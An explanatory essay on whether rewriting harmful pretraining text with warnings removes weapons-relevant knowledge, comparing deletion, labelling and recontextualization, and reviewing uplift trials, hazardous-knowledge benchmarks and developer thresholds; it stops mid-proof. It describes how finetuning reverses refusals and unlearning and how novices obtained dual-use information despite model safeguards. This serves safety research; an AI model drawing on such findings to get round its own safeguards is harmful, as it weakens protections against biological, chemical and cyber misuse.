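# Why recontextualizing training text leaves weapons-relevant technical knowledge intact

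## The choice between deleting and rewriting harmful training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they know from text that developers collect, mainly from the internet. Some of that text is harmful, ranging from racist abuse to technical material that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or computer attack. A developer who finds such a document before training can delete it, or can have another model rewrite it so that the same material appears with criticism, a warning or a teaching purpose. Researchers call the second method recontextualization. The choice between the two methods affects the finished model most importantly when the material is technical, because a model can still learn instructions that come with a warning.

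### How a model acquires knowledge from text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of a passage from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. This stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers often finish with a short phase on selected, higher-quality text, which they call annealing or midtraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of deletion, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion annealing tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Anyone who wants to keep a subject out of a model has to check the text used in both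 phases.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by finetuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. That dataset might pair questions with good answers and harmful requests with refusals. Outsiders with a copy of the weights can also finetune the model on any data they choose.

What happens to a single fact during pretraining? Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, took partly trained versions of OLMo, an openly documented model, and resumed pretraining while slipping in passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon. No model could have met these facts before. In one condition the same passage went in ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each step the researchers measured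 ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the last words of a test sentence ("Zorgon's leadership"). Some test sentences copied the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements. The gain from one exposure is then

gain = ℓ(at the peak shortly after the exposure) − ℓ(just before the exposure).

On average, ℓ jumped after the exposures for all three kinds of sentence, most for the copies and least for the combinations, then fell as training moved on to other text. On this account, a model learns a fact through many small gains, each of which partly fades. The gains add up if the fact recurs across the corpus, but the model may never retain a fact that appears very rarely.

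The training signal in this procedure comes from the words that state the fact, whether or not the writer approves of what the passage describes. The model also improves on paraphrased sentences, which indicates that it learns more than the exact wording.

### Why developers intervene in the text itself

Training the finished model to refuse would be simpler than changing the corpus, but it acts on the model's responses and leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Most production systems rely on this kind of later training, according to Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that later training merely draws them out in usable form.

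Refusals also wear off easily. In *Safety Pretraining*, the main work in favour of rewriting, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned several small models to refuse harmful requests. After this, all of them had an attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer) close to zero. They then finetuned the same models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and the attack success rate of the model with ordinary pretraining rose to 38.8%.

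Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, has not done much better. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this type within several hundred finetuning steps or fewer, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, likewise say that finetuning can rapidly reverse unlearning done after pretraining. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, the developer cannot recall them after release. A safeguard that has to withstand finetuning by anyone who downloads the model probably has to start in the training data.

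### Four ways to treat a harmful document

Suppose the corpus contains a forum post that explains step by step how to pick a common door lock and encourages the reader to try it on a neighbour's house.

The developer can keep the harmful text, in which case the model learns from both the steps it describes and its tone. Much harmful text is kept by default because the simple filters in common use (lists of banned websites, searches for profanity) catch only a small part of it.

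A second option is to label the harmful text. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token at random positions in flagged text, at a rate of 5% of its length, so that the model would associate the token with harmful material. When the model later writes an answer, a search program compares several continuations and drops the half that make the warning token most probable. The flagged text stays in the corpus, including any technical steps it contains.

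Rewriting replaces the post with a new text, such as a lesson by a locksmith or a conversation between a parent and a child about burglary. Maini and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to produce a corpus of about 100 billion tokens this way. A model trained on the new text is meant to still learn about the subject, but in a setting that explains the danger. Developers also rewrite web pages for reasons unrelated to safety. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses a large model to improve ordinary documents, on the hypothesis that they contain useful knowledge in a poor form, so its method is meant to preserve that knowledge.

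Deletion removes harmful text from the training data so that the model never learns the steps it describes. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents using a keyword list and a trained classifier. Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens and leaving the rest of each document in place.

Developers can mix these treatments. Maini and colleagues scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5, rewrote those with scores of 1 to 3, and turned the worst documents into moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. Commercial practice may be much simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data before pretraining and safety training afterwards, and lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

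### What a model knows and what it tends to do

Suppose a model has learned how to pick a lock but refuses to explain it. The method is part of its knowledge, while the refusal reflects a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. A second model was trained on no text about lock-picking but tries to answer every question, so it confidently gives instructions that don't work. Neither model helps a burglar who asks only once. But a cleverly worded prompt or a little finetuning may get the method out of the first model, whereas the second can't provide a method until somebody supplies one.

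Rathi and Radford used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and deleted it from the training data. When asked a health question, one of the resulting models wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

Knowledge and propensity can change separately, so they need separate tests. An attack success rate mostly measures propensity. To measure knowledge, a researcher asks factual questions and counts correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues did this with questions on proxy knowledge, which is close to hazardous biology but safe enough to test openly. The headline result of Maini and colleagues is a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% with all their measures together. This is a large improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't show how much knowledge a determined user could still extract. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that deletion works well against precise knowledge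 and poorly against general propensities.

### The case for rewriting

Maini and colleagues favor rewriting because "removing unsafe content entirely risks discarding valuable information", including science and history such as the Holocaust. Sam and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, also favor it because complete removal may deprive a model of too many capabilities. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political concern, arguing that the filters used to remove harmful text can also suppress historical events or unwelcome viewpoints.

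The measured loss from deleting harmful text is smaller than one might expect. Across nine standard benchmarks, the model that Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text averaged 42.7%, against 42.8% for the model trained on everything. In the follow-up by Sam and colleagues, the safe-only model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, against 12.7% for a model that had received rewritten text and the other safety data from the start. This result fits better with the argument that deletion removes useful knowledge, but the second model had also seen more synthetic text, and the researchers attribute gains of this kind to the quality of that text. General benchmarks are also a poor test here, because their scores would barely change if a model lost its knowledge of one specialist field. That loss could still matter a lot to the people who work in the field.

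The other reason is that a model may need to understand harm to respond well to it. When Maini and colleagues restricted training to the safest text, the attack success rate after the mathematics finetuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten harmful documents lowered it to 33.6%. They argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

It is plausible that a model must learn from insults and incitement before it can learn to refuse to produce them, but Rathi and Radford found something different for technical knowledge. They trained models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as a model trained on everything, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Deleting whole documents worked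 badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that a model can tell familiar from unfamiliar material fairly easily, which is enough for a refusal. Medicine is only a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge, and the models were small (1.8 billion parameters), but the result counts against the idea that a model must learn a procedure before it can learn to refuse to explain it.

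### What the claim is, and what does not follow from it

Changing a text's framing does not by itself remove its technical content. Framing means the parts of a text that express its stance, tone, purpose, speaker and warnings. Technical content means the facts, quantities, materials, steps and corrections of errors that a reader could act on. If only the framing changes, the model still trains on the same technical content. In the lock-picking case, "burglars do the following, which is why you should buy a better lock" can introduce the same steps as the original post.

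A rewriter may leave out steps as well as change the framing. The new text is then (F′, T′), where T′ contains less than T, and any protection against learning the steps comes from the omission. Advocates of rewriting describe aims that support both keeping and removing technical content. Maini and colleagues want to "preserve essential factual information" and also to avoid "propagating dangerous content". Sam and colleagues want the model to "know about" a topic, with discussion at a high level. These aims are compatible in the example that Maini and colleagues print, a web page about a postcard of a lynching, because the facts worth keeping are not instructions. They conflict when the text describes a dangerous procedure, since the sentences that contain the factual information are also the dangerous ones.

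Rewriting can still be useful. Harassment and hate speech require no technical knowledge, so a developer mostly wants to make the model less likely to produce them, and the drop from 43.8% to 33.6% is evidence that rewritten text can help. Many users will also never try to remove a safeguard, even from an open-weight model.

Deletion may not be sufficient either. According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless someone supplies it through later training or in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions on proxy knowledge well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and that none of their defences withstood finetuning combined with such a passage.

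Deletion also has to be thorough. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the scraps of French in them. Even when a corpus is well filtered, further training can add protection. Glarou and Jaggi interleaved pretraining on filtered text with steps that trained the model not to predict medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical finetuning to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical articles as they did after filtering alone.

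## Which technical knowledge gives real help to an attacker

The case for deleting technical content assumes that attackers mainly lack facts and procedures, and that a model could supply them. If they mainly lack something else, such as laboratory practice, it matters less whether a rewritten document keeps its steps. The evidence supports the assumption fairly well for biology, although knowledge helps a novice less than test scores suggest. The assumption is weaker for computer attacks, which depend heavily on general programming skill.

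### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the added chance that a person succeeds at a harmful task because of help from a model, compared with the other sources available to that person:

uplift = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with other sources alone).

Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of opening a lock after an evening with library books and videos, and a 15% chance if they also use a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 5 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio of the two chances instead, which is 1.5 here. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot made no difference.

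A dangerous fact adds no uplift if the attacker would have found it anyway. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model with search tools can find harmful information with a simple search, the user could probably run the same search without the model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) likewise say that, for some of the dual-use biology they test, a low-skilled person could readily find most of the information online. But a beginner may miss a public fact or not see why it matters, so a model that finds and sorts public information could provide uplift without containing anything secret.

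### What a model can supply and what a document can carry

The simplest kind of help is a published fact, such as what is inside a lock or which tool fits it. Ordered procedures are also easy to write down, and they add the sequence, the quantities and the signs that it is time for the next step. These details can be harder to find than single facts, because someone must have worked them out and published them together.

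If a beginner follows every step and the lock stays shut, an experienced locksmith can list the likely causes and explain how to tell them apart. A training document can contain this kind of troubleshooting advice only if its writer described the failure, and many instructions cover only the case where everything works.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by watching and practicing and can't fully put into words, such as the feel of a pin moving inside a lock. In a biology lab, it includes keeping a culture free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A document conveys little of this. A model can describe healthy cells or comment on a photograph, but the user still has to do the work by hand.

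A model may also help an attacker through general reasoning, much as a good mechanic who has never read about lock-picking might work out how to open an unfamiliar lock from a diagram. The model learns this ability from its whole corpus and from later training, so deleting the harmful documents would leave most of it in place. The choice between deleting and rewriting those documents therefore mainly affects facts, procedures and written error correction.

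### What the knowledge benchmarks test

Most experiments on hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues designed to measure such knowledge without publishing it. Specialists first described the stages of a possible attack in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about what an attacker might need to know. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. One version of the set has 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

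The questions cover knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. Some cover research that a person would have to understand before attempting the dangerous work. Others cover a component, such as one part of a cyberweapon. In chemistry, ordinary and sensitive questions often fall under the same topic, so the writers chose questions near the boundary between them. They also removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

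A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A high score doesn't ensure that a model can combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

A high score may not even show knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that a program that always chooses the longest answer gets 46% of the original biology questions right, while random guessing would get 25%. They trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the same set. A rule that uses no biology can therefore achieve most of that model's improvement over guessing.

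They made two stricter versions. For the Robust subset, they removed every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question, which left 868. The Verified Cloze subset has 1,076 questions and hides the options from the model. The researchers instead measure how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, corrected for length:

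score(answer) = log P(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer.

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length is necessary because a long string of words is almost always less probable than a short one. Because the model processes each option separately, it can't use clues such as one option being more detailed than the rest. Accuracy well above chance on this version is therefore better evidence that the model has learned the fact.

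Current commercial models score near the ceiling on the original set. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.0% on the biology questions, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity, with production safeguards switched off. The preceding model, Grok 4.5, did slightly better in biology and chemistry, so the set may no longer be much help in judging which of two strong models is more dangerous. It is still useful in deletion experiments on small models, which test whether the score stays close to chance.

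The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to testing error correction. Its questions, many of which include images, cover practical problems in virology experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for selecting exactly the correct ones, so guessing rarely succeeds. Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions without images, even though they could spend 15 to 30 minutes on each one and use any resource except language models and colleagues.

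Reflection, the company that developed Beam, ran 13 open-weight models on this test and three similar ones. The scores below come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert reference | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems with written answers | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |
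| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Practical virology | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 100 | 31% | 61% |

On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. xAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6 on the VCT, but that test includes images, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Because the 13 models are open-weight, written answers at or above expert level on these subjects are already publicly available, and deleting the knowledge from a new model would only avoid adding another source.

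None of these tests has a person attempt a practical task. The questions come from specialists, who use technical language and already know which details matter. A beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer.

### Novices with models at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight benchmarks, including the VCT and the pathogen test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use a choice of leading models from 2025. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who had worked without models, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

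This is good evidence that public knowledge can still produce uplift. The comparison group could search the same internet for hours and did much worse. If a model added nothing when the facts were already online, the two groups should have scored about the same.

However, the study's measure of success was narrow, since participants could do well by passing on the model's answers, and the models alone often outscored the people who used them. The sample was also small. Ten people without a technical education answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming and design tasks. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

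### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether such help leads to results in the laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts, where they had 39 four-hour sessions available. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

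The tasks modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a common gene-therapy vector standing in for a dangerous virus. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Two more covered pipetting and measuring genetic material. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

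Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which had no models. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly lowering the success rate, having no effect or greatly raising it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

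Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that access to models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, which could matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks.

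Results on the separate tasks suggest which kinds of help worked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among everyone assigned to a group, but reached it among those who attended nearly all sessions. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for this work. DNA assembly also required the models to analyze sequences and recommend exact materials, and they often got these wrong. People with models sent in their first requests for materials earlier than the others, but asked for the right materials about equally often. A wrong detail in a procedure can set a beginner back weeks, and the beginner has little means of spotting it.

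Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the view that people learn manual technique by watching. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. For common techniques with plenty of videos, tacit skill may be less of a barrier than biosecurity specialists have assumed.

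The trial did not detect a difference between the groups, but both already had the internet, so it measured only what a model adds to public knowledge. Neither the trial nor the computer-based study tested deletion directly, which would require comparing people using a model trained on virology text with people using one trained on data with that text filtered out. Hong and colleagues also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, gave participants a simplified version of DNA assembly, and let them do the tasks separately, so their results don't show whether a novice could complete a whole project.

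Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 (GPT-5 arrived partway through), and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems. No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the test with models from 2026. The newer evidence on people comes from planning exercises. Reflection asked 20 people without a scientific education to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. For scoring, specialists listed 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. No group worked without a model, so the exercise can only show whether one model helps more than the other. Reflection says that the study cannot capture tacit knowledge or show that a plan would work, and that its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

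Anthropic used a similar method earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of this type found notable uplift and contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. These exercises test whether a model can supply facts and put them in order. The laboratory trial suggests that a better plan raises the chance of success by less than the plan's score would imply.

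### How developers set their thresholds

Developers decide how to release a model using thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards and are often defined by who would benefit. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. According to the commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons. Most of these statements admit uncertainty and don't measure how much the models would help.

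Anthropic also separates help with existing chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) from help with novel ones (CB-2). It treated Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability.

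Parts of the procedure for making a known weapon may exist in documents that a developer could delete from the training data. No document contains a finished procedure for a weapon that nobody has made, so a model that helped design one would have to reason from wider scientific knowledge. Deletion is therefore probably better suited to the threshold for known weapons than to the one for new weapons.

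Other companies use different standards. xAI places Grok 4.6 below its own thresholds and expects only "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", even though the model's VCT score is far above the experts' 21.1% on the text-only questions. Reflection rates Beam's effect as limited because Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Under that relative standard, if every open-weight model became more dangerous at the same pace, each new one could still receive the lowest rating.

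### Biology, chemistry and computer attacks

Biology gives the premise its best support. Much of the relevant knowledge is specialized, so a developer can remove a fairly narrow body of text, and novices without that knowledge do much worse on practical questions even when they can search the internet. But some modern biology is done on a computer, where general coding ability can make up for some missing expertise. Reflection tested 13 models on ten routine DNA-design tasks using programming tools, and 11 solved every task at least once in three attempts, although Reflection did not check the designs in a laboratory.

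Chemical attacks also require materials and physical work, so a lack of tacit skill and equipment should limit a novice in a similar way. The evidence for this is thinner because the laboratory trial covered only biology. The topics in WMDP's chemistry questions, such as the synthesis and purchase of chemicals, range from harmless to highly sensitive, so filtering by topic would remove a lot of ordinary chemistry along with the dangerous part.

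A computer attack consists of text and code and needs no laboratory work, so a model with the right tools can carry out steps itself. Li and colleagues divide an attack into four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and building a way to use it, breaking in, and acting once inside. They describe the second stage as often the hardest, and they test models on it with questions that involve reasoning about source code and interpreting network data, among other things. A model can learn to do both from ordinary programming material, which a developer could hardly remove from a coding assistant's training data.

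Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 suggests that the model's cyber skill probably reflects general gains in capability, not targeted training. The results for Grok 4.6 also separate knowledge from skill. The model answered 90.1% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly but scored 39.8% on a test that uses publicly cataloged software flaws in sandboxed imitations of real services. Its lower score on the harder test is probably not due to a lack of the facts that WMDP covers.

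Specialized training may still make a difference. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes the model's relative weakness in cyber offense and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. But Mythos 5.1 is also more capable in general, so this comparison can't show whether specialized training caused the gap. And "relevant training" could mean practice on hacking tasks late in development, which deleting documents from pretraining would not affect.

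Removing cyber knowledge also has a greater downside. Li and colleagues warn that it may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest giving approved security professionals an unrestricted model and everyone else a limited one. Anthropic does something similar by offering the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, with a different level of safeguards. The skill stays in the weights in both cases, so the arrangement works only while nobody outside the company can copy them.

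## What a rewrite changes and what it keeps

In the pipeline that Maini and colleagues built, what happens to the facts, procedures and error correction in a dangerous document depends on how harmful the document looks. Openly harmful texts become refusals and moral lessons, which have little room for technical detail. Milder texts become lessons that are supposed to keep every core idea. The instructions for these lessons include detailed rules about tone but none about quantities, materials or steps.

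### How the pipeline sorts documents

The source material is FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Two programs score each page on the 0-to-5 safety scale. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model that receives the page and a written scoring guide. The other is a much smaller classifier trained to imitate the scores GPT-4o-mini gave to sample pages. The pipeline uses the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also produces more false alarms. In a test on new pages, the combined score flagged 95% of those that GPT-4o-mini had rated 1 or above, while a profanity checker flagged 3%.

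The scoring guide is mostly about language and suitability. Mild profanity scores 1, a stereotype about a social group scores 3, and a slur scores 4. Technical detail affects the score in only a few cases. A brief mention of weapons or crimes "without detailed descriptions" scores 3, a detailed reference to illegal activity scores 4, and instruction in harmful acts scores 5.

An openly criminal manual should therefore score 4 or 5. But a laboratory protocol in neutral scientific prose contains no slurs, threats or crimes, so it could plausibly score 0 and enter the corpus unchanged. The extra toxic examples used to train the smaller classifier came from the forum 4chan and two collections of hateful or abusive text, so they would hardly help it recognize a dangerous protocol.

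A sorting error can also send the rewriter, which handles scores of 1 to 3, a page that should have become a refusal. The combined score identified only 75% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or above.

### What the rewriting prompts ask for

Llama 3.1 8B rewrites each page using a prompt template that the program picks at random. Maini and colleagues report 12 templates and print seven: a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED Talk, a conversation between parent and child, a conversation between friends, and a YouTube video for children. All seven are aimed at middle school students. The resulting corpus is called SafeWeb.

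Six of the seven templates instruct the model to keep the core or original ideas. The textbook template requires it to present all of them "without eliminating them", explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The model may remove or rephrase harmful and traumatic content, but no template mentions quantities, materials or the order of steps. The closest instruction is a line in the textbook template that troubling ideas should not appear "as directives". A model could follow it by changing "mix the flour" to "bakers mix the flour".

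The rule about single sentences suits propaganda, where one quotable line can do damage. It offers little protection against a procedure, because the danger comes from combining steps that may each be harmless.

An early prompt asked for a summary "avoiding explicit details", but the researchers replaced it because the results were "overly sanitized" and often skipped critical details. A revised prompt still lost key points, so they asked GPT-4o how to change the prompts to make rewrites omit less. They preferred a version that tells the model to use its discretion to filter out harmful content, but also to retain as much knowledge as possible and not to eliminate any ideas. This is a sensible way to improve rewrites of most web pages, but when the text describes a dangerous procedure, it discourages the omissions that would have provided protection.

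Relying on Llama 3.1 8B to decide which details to cut is also risky. The researchers had tried Llama models as scorers and found they often overrated danger. The 8B model gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, partly because of "potential radiation exposure". A model that makes this kind of mistake might cut harmless details and keep dangerous ones.

### Refusals and moral lessons

For pages with a score of 4 or 5, a model writes a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and may suggest an alternative. These dialogues make up RefuseWeb. The assistant has no reason to give technical steps in a refusal, but the user's request might contain some because the model is prompted to include "problematic elements from the original text" in it. The prompt's list of harmful categories includes hacking and physical harm but doesn't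 name biological or chemical weapons.

Llama 3.1 8B then turns the dialogues into the Moral Education set, a collection of short educational articles that focus on the ethical principle. It works from the dialogue rather than the original page, so any step the dialogue left out should normally be missing from the article too.

The pipeline comes close to replacing the worst pages with different text, unless the developer also keeps the originals with warning tags.

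### Why the aim suits an atrocity and fails for a procedure

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) draws a distinction close to the one between framing and technical content. A data hazard is a risk from specific content, such as a blueprint for a weapon. An evocation hazard comes from the way a text presents its content, since a vivid description can affect people in ways that dry prose does not. A calm rewrite reduces the evocation hazard, but the data hazard remains unless the rewriter removes the data. A warning may also add what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, by showing which of many public ideas is especially powerful.

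The aim of preserving essential facts works for history, as Maini and colleagues' example of a lynching postcard shows. The original caption gives the year (1920), the place (Duluth, Minnesota) and the number of victims (three), and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The paper prints only the opening of the rewritten version. In it, a child has seen an old postcard of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism. This opening omits the year, the place and the number of victims, and adds the detail of the trees.

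Even so, a reader learns that lynchings happened and why they were wrong, which is arguably the essential part. Including the exact date and place would have made the rewrite better history without making it less safe. The rewriter can therefore keep any number of facts.

A rewrite that keeps the essential facts of a working procedure also keeps the dangerous steps, because those steps are the essential facts. Sam and colleagues, who reuse the same rewritten datasets, describe the aim as preserving "useful factual or domain knowledge", which in a technical field includes working methods.

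### A bread recipe in four settings

Suppose that baking bread were dangerous and a developer found this post: "Only fools buy bread. Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 7 g of dried yeast. Knead the dough, let it rise until it doubles in size, shape it and bake it." The insult is framing. The technical content consists of four quantities, an order of steps and a sign that the dough is ready. Here are four possible rewrites:

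- **Warning:** "Careless people mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 7 g of dried yeast. They knead the dough, wait until it doubles in size, shape it and bake it. Ovens cause serious burns, so never copy them."
- **History lesson:** "For centuries, families mixed about 500 g of flour with water, salt and yeast. They kneaded the dough, let it rise, shaped it and baked it. Many people suffered burns."
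- **Critical review:** "The recipe's 350 g of water is right for 500 g of flour, but 7 g of dried yeast is too much. With 3 g and a longer rise, the bread would taste better."
- **Refusal:** A user asks how to make bread from 500 g of flour. The assistant declines because ovens cause burns, and suggests a bakery.

| Detail in the original | Warning | History lesson | Critical review | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
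| 500 g of flour | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept in the user's request |
| 350 g of water | Kept | Amount lost | Kept | Lost |
| 10 g of salt | Kept | Amount lost | Lost | Lost |
| 7 g of dried yeast | Kept | Amount lost | Kept, with a correction | Lost |
| Order of steps | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Rise until doubled | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Insult to the reader | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

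All four rewrites remove the insult, so a classifier for abusive language would accept them all. Someone could still learn to bake from the warning. The review loses some details but corrects an error in the original, so it could be more useful to a baker who already knows the steps.

The format of a rewrite doesn't determine which details it keeps. A history lesson could include all four quantities, and the user in a refusal could recite the entire recipe before asking for help. So a developer who knows only that a corpus consists of lessons and refusals doesn't know how much technical content remains.

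### When a rewrite removes knowledge

Information theory gives an exact condition. Let K be the fact in question, such as the amount of salt, D the original document and R the rewrite. The conditional entropy H(K|D) measures how much uncertainty about K remains, on average, for someone who has read D. If n answers are still possible and equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits. The rewrite removes knowledge of K only if

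H(K|R) > H(K|D).

Suppose a reader begins with eight equally likely amounts of salt, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The original post gives the amount, so H(K|D) = 0. The warning also gives it, so H(K|R) = 0 and the rewrite has removed nothing. A reader of the refusal still has all 3 bits. If the review had called the bread bland, and this ruled out the four largest amounts, 2 bits would remain, so the rewrite would have removed most of the fact but not all of it.

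Tone does not appear in the condition, so adding a disclaimer can't satisfy it.

The condition must hold for the uncertainty that remains after the model has trained on the whole corpus. Omitting a recipe from one document achieves little if another document contains it.

### Details from the rewriter's own memory

Could a rewrite reveal more about K than the original did? It can't if the rewriter knows nothing about K except what D contains. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem about information. Write I(K;D) for the information that D carries about K, which is the uncertainty that reading D removes: H(K) − H(K|D). The inequality is then

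I(K;R) ≤ I(K;D), or equivalently H(K|R) ≥ H(K|D).

The proof counts the information that D and R together carry about K in two ways:

I(K;D) + I(K;R|D) = I(K;R) + I(K;D|R).

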